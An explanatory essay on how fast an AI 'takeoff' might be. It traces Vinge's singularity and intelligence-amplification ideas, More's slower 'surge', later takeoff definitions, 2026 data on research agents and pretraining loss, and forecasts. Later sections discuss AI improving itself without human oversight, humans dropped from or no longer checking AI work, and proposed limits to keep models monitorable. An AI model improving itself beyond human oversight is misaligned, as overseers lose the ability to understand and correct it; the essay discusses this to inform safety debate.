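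If people keep doing part of the work at their old pace, the gains shrink as the computers improve, which is the opposite of Vinge's slow start and explosive finish. His version makes more sense if IA eventually improves the people themselves, for example through close links to the brain.

Vinge also suggested watching how large computer systems are built. If engineers kept using conventional, deterministic programming, he would bet against a singularity. He thought one was probably coming if the most powerful computers began to get their results from unpredictable methods more like biology. He guessed that in ten or fifteen years, the best descriptions of such systems might be in terms of animals.

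Modern AI fits this sign rather well. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) explains that developers mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and calls this process "much simpler and less interpretable" than ordinary software may appear from afar. Vinge's second possibility therefore looks less likely than it did in 1998. Vinge's first was not a much better prediction of the route, because today's strongest models run in large data centres and not on swarms of tiny devices.

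By 2005, Vinge was presenting IA as a way to make a soft takeoff more likely, or at least a fast one easier to manage. Better tools might let researchers keep up with events as a runaway approached. He conceded that this might not slow the transition, but it could leave some room for thought and control, which a hard takeoff would not. He compared the warning signs of a hard takeoff to those of an avalanche or an earthquake, and imagined it starting as a side effect of a harmless experiment or as a marketing coup.

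Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, added that IA "could proceed in a gradual way". He had long compared the Singularity to the rise of humans among the animals, but by then he thought it might be more like the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex life appeared about half a billion years ago. That took millions of years, and he thought the coming era might produce as much variety in decades. People and their early enhancements would be there at the start, able to keep up with the first events and perhaps influence them.

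He didn't expect them to keep up forever. He noted that a network of people and machines can include only a few billion people, whereas the machine side has much more room to grow. In the same talk, he said that the developments of recent years felt like "not a trend, but an avalanche".

### More's surge

Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the extropian movement, thought Vinge had the speed wrong. He set out his objections in a 1998 commentary, which also appears in Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*. He disputed the assumptions that superintelligence will follow quickly and almost automatically from human-level AI, and that everything will change within hours, days or at most weeks of superintelligence arriving.

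More did not doubt that human-level AI would come, but he pointed out that human scientists already have human-level intelligence and had not yet made anything smarter. He argued that an AI that only thought faster would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. He also argued that a community of people could match its speed by dividing the work. This is his weakest point, because people can't work at the same time on steps that must follow one another.

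More's case against the second assumption is stronger. To change the world, a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of which would keep working at their usual pace. Without advanced robots or nanotechnology, physical changes would also take time. He therefore expected a surge, in which progress speeds up more than people are used to but never jumps.

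He gave business computing as an example of such a delay. Companies had used computers for decades, but he saw the effect on productivity only in the mid-1990s, after they had reorganised their work around the machines. He said in More and Kurzweil (2002), *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, that practice tends to lag behind technology, yet forecasters rarely allow for this. He expected the change no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century.

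According to More, superintelligence would most likely come from joining people and machines more closely, as in Vinge's IA routes. Many people could then have it soon after the first person did, and the world would change faster than with a lone superintelligence. He also expected people to be at different stages at the same time.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil agreed about the surge but doubted that culture would hold it back. He replied that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely affected the long-term growth of technology. But wars and depressions end, while each new technology brings another delay before people use it well.

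Kurzweil also described exponential growth as slow at first and then explosive once it passes the "knee of the curve". An exponential curve has no such point, and where it appears to bend depends on the graph's scale. People living through exponential growth could therefore argue indefinitely about when the change began, which is how Vinge described a soft takeoff in 2005.

More's obstacles would affect some fields more than others. A mathematical proof needs no experiments, clinical trials or factories, and a proof checker like Lean can confirm it. A new drug still has to go through trials, and a new kind of chip may need a new factory. AI research is in between, since most of it is software but the experiments need a lot of computing time. Change could therefore be sudden in mathematics and gradual in medicine, even with the same AI.

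### Three ways to time a takeoff

Later writers tried to define the speed of a takeoff more exactly, but they chose different things to measure.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs by the time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano instead used economic growth, calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. "Slow" is misleading because doubling in four years would require growth of 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent a year, the world economy takes about 23 years to double.

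In a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being readily able to do 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by economic value, to being readily able to do all of them. He thought there was about an even chance that this would take less than three years.

The same events can be gradual by one of the three measures and sudden by another. In an imaginary example, AI becomes able to do 20 per cent of cognitive work in January 2028 and all of it in July 2029. Superintelligence follows in January 2030. But factories and power stations take time to build, and laws take time to change, so world output doubles over the four years from 2029 to 2032 and again in 2033 alone.

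| Writer | What is measured | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence | 6 months, a moderate takeoff |
| Christiano | Whether a four-year doubling of output comes before a one-year doubling | It does, so the takeoff is slow |
| Davidson | Time from 20 to 100 per cent of cognitive tasks | 18 months, half of his middle estimate |

The example's six-month transition falls between Vinge's 2005 definitions, since it is far longer than the 100 hours of a hard takeoff but shorter than the years of a soft one. If the transition includes the economic upheaval, it lasts about five years and counts as soft.

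Conversely, a takeoff can be gradual by Bostrom's and Davidson's measures but fast by Christiano's. This could happen if AI improved steadily over thirty years but governments kept it out of most jobs until the end, then lifted the restrictions all at once. Output might then double within a year, with no four-year doubling before it.

An economy might also speed up abruptly without any superhuman mind. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, described two modes of growth. In the familiar slow mode, people's preference for having things now rather than later limits the return on investment. In the fast mode, only the world's total wealth limits investment. A switch from the slow mode to the fast one would look sudden in the economic figures, but it would be a singularity in Vinge's sense only if superhuman intelligence came with it.

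Bostrom's measure is therefore the closest to what Vinge had in mind. It is also the most useful for judging whether people could keep up, because experts could still act in the months between an AI they can follow and one they can't. Christiano's is more useful for judging how quickly ordinary life would change.

### When machines replace researchers

People limit the speed of any project they take part in, so gradual change is most likely to become sudden when machines begin to replace researchers rather than assist them. AI companies have begun to publish figures on how far this shift has gone.

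OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, finish research tasks without help. In October they completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Their success rate was 79 per cent at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users.

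These figures cover the tasks researchers chose to hand over, which may have been the ones that suited the agents best. Researchers probably also try harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's view that humans are still central to AI development.

An agent that completes half of its three-hour tasks is still far from replacing a researcher. A working week contains about thirteen such tasks. If each one depends on the one before, and the agent has the same chance of success every time, its chance of getting through the week without help is one half to the thirteenth power, or about 1 in 8,000.

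| Chance of finishing one task | Chance of finishing 13 in a row |
|---|---|
| 46% | 1 in 24,000 |
| 79% | 5% |
| 95% | 51% |
| 99% | 88% |

Real agents can do better than this because they can notice a failure and try again, and much research doesn't form a single chain. But the pattern probably still holds. While the success rate on short tasks climbs from 46 to 79 per cent, agents remain assistants, because someone has to step in nearly every week. As the rate rises from 79 to 99 per cent, they become able to complete most weeks' work alone. Steady improvement on short tasks could thus produce a fairly abrupt change in who does the research.

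Cost may slow the change a little. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. The company's costs are presumably lower than its list prices, but at this level of use, AI is expensive as an assistant and not yet obviously cheap as a replacement for researchers.

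### Has progress already sped up?

On 22 November, Pachocki published a record of how well OpenAI's models predict text, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. In pretraining, the main stage of learning, a model practises predicting the next piece of text. The loss measures its errors, so lower is better. Perplexity expresses the same result as roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing between.

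Two days later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The paper fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Until February 2026, the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity's annual fall went from 2 per cent to 14 per cent. The usual scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training data, would suggest a slowdown.

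A sharp bend in a curve can have many causes. In gw (2026), *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the company may have applied two years of ordinary human research in a few months, with plenty of unused computing power available. The writer doesn't claim to be certain, but thinks any other explanation has to account for the bend better than this one.

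On the fitted lines, the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026, and by about 0.12 in the nine months after that. The total of 0.19 over four years averages just under 0.05 a year. If the recent months mostly delivered delayed gains, that average is a better guide to the underlying pace than the recent rate of 0.156 a year, and the pace should drop once OpenAI has caught up. If it stays near 0.156 through 2027, catching up will no longer be a convincing explanation for the faster decline.

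Two broad indices of AI capability, ECI and MCI, don't show the same bend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In a research note of 5 December, METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning before an answer.

Capability can also jump while loss barely changes. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with nearly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss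 does not depend on reinforcement learning.

Even the capability measures give conflicting results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures and checked which best predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models like o3. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compares an index from Anthropic with one from Epoch AI. Todd thinks they most likely differ because Anthropic's has more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on hard mathematics. Todd would watch Anthropic's more closely, because coding agents matter more for starting a feedback loop.

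The evidence for faster progress is good, but it is weak evidence for a loop, because better reasoning models and a repaired training process can both speed up progress without AI having done the research. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, as soon as 2027. That would be much closer to what Vinge meant, since AI would be helping to improve the process that makes AI.

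### Forecasts from November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, shortened its forecasts on 10 November. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The authors now give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

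Together, these forecasts imply that the transition would take less than twelve months. AI would replace the best researchers in 2027 and beat top experts at nearly everything before the end of that year. This would be a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms. People would have much more warning than Vinge's 100 hours, but hardly enough time to write and pass a law.

The group's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. This is a direct sign of the right kind of feedback, but one laboratory is a small sample, and research can move faster for a while without continuing to accelerate.

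The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil sees an even chance of full automation by 2040.

The two forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest. Full automation includes work that needs robots, factories and customers, so it could come well after AI surpasses experts at intellectual tasks. A one-in-five chance of an explosion within about two years is also high for something so consequential. The forecasts still differ on how likely an explosion is in that time, and the AI Futures Project's will be easy to check at the end of 2027.

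The date of full automation does not determine how gradual the change will be. If full automation arrives in 2040, it could follow a decade of steady replacement or a sudden advance in 2039. Timing and pace were also separate in More's 2002 forecast. His best guess was the middle of the century, but his reason for expecting a surge had nothing to do with the date.

### Is IA the safer route?

Vinge observed in 2010 that many people who look forward to the Singularity regard IA as the comfortable way to get there. If people themselves became smarter step by step, they might understand the change as well as they understood earlier revolutions. The writer David Brin pictured the computer as an extra layer of the brain that supplies processing power while the human part still provides the desires and goals, so that the most powerful minds would still want what people want.

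Vinge had hoped for something like this in 1993 and was disappointed. After reviewing his own list of IA projects, he was sure only that they deserved consideration and might provide more options. Some seemed "a little scarey on their face".

One of his worries was human aggression. Millions of years of evolution have led people to treat competition as deadly, even where the losers could simply join the winners. A mind built from nothing might be more benign than one "based on fang and talon". His friend Mike Gannis later made the same case, joking that he would trust only himself to become a god first. Vinge accepted the argument about aggression and said any analysis of IA should take it into account.

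The comparison favours machines less in 2026 than it did then. Gannis was thinking of machines "designed de novo", but today's models learn from human writing, including writing about rivalry and war. They may still turn out gentler than people, but not because they were designed from scratch. Enhanced people also have familiar motives, and most have families, reputations and laws to think of, an advantage Vinge didn't mention.

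An informal reviewer of the 1993 paper raised another worry, that IA for individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Ordinary software seems unlikely to do this, because a good program can spread to millions of people quickly. But few people outside a wealthy company or government could afford the strongest help. Using $23,000 worth of AI every working day would cost nearly $6 million a year at list prices. Brain implants would probably spread more slowly still, because each one needs surgery.

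Vinge proposed two remedies in 2005. He thought nobody could ban secret military research on IA, so he wanted much more public research alongside it. He also wanted as many people as possible to benefit, partly for fairness and partly because he thought humanity as a whole was already wiser than any one person. Both remedies need time. If enhancement improves slowly, a second group can catch up with the first and rules can follow, but if the first group gains a large advantage in a month, it may not have to share anything.

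The safety of IA therefore depends largely on its being gradual. Vinge recognised this in 2010, when he said that extreme IA would not be especially safe if it happened abruptly. In 1998 he had thought it might well be explosive once it arrived. He had also imagined two states, each sure that the first to reach superintelligence would win, taking bigger and bigger risks in the final hours of the race. He called that a possible extinction event, and the danger would be little reduced if one side was using enhanced generals.

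The more immediate problem is that IA may turn into full automation as people are dropped from the human-machine team. Vinge argued in 1993 that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a ban merely ensures someone else gets it first. Similarly, once people slow the team down, a company that keeps them for safety risks losing to one that doesn't. Even where people stay, they may stop checking a system that is nearly always right, so keeping them would not guarantee much control.

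Some developers now want to resist this pressure by agreement. Kaplan writes that AI must not improve itself without human oversight while so much about controlling it remains uncertain. Pachocki has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. That would preserve much of what made IA attractive to Vinge in 2005, since people would have time to keep up.

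But a limit on one measure may not slow the others. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Laboratories could also use the wait to find better ways to train. Once allowed to cross the limit, they might apply all those improvements at once, causing the kind of sudden jump the rule was meant to prevent.
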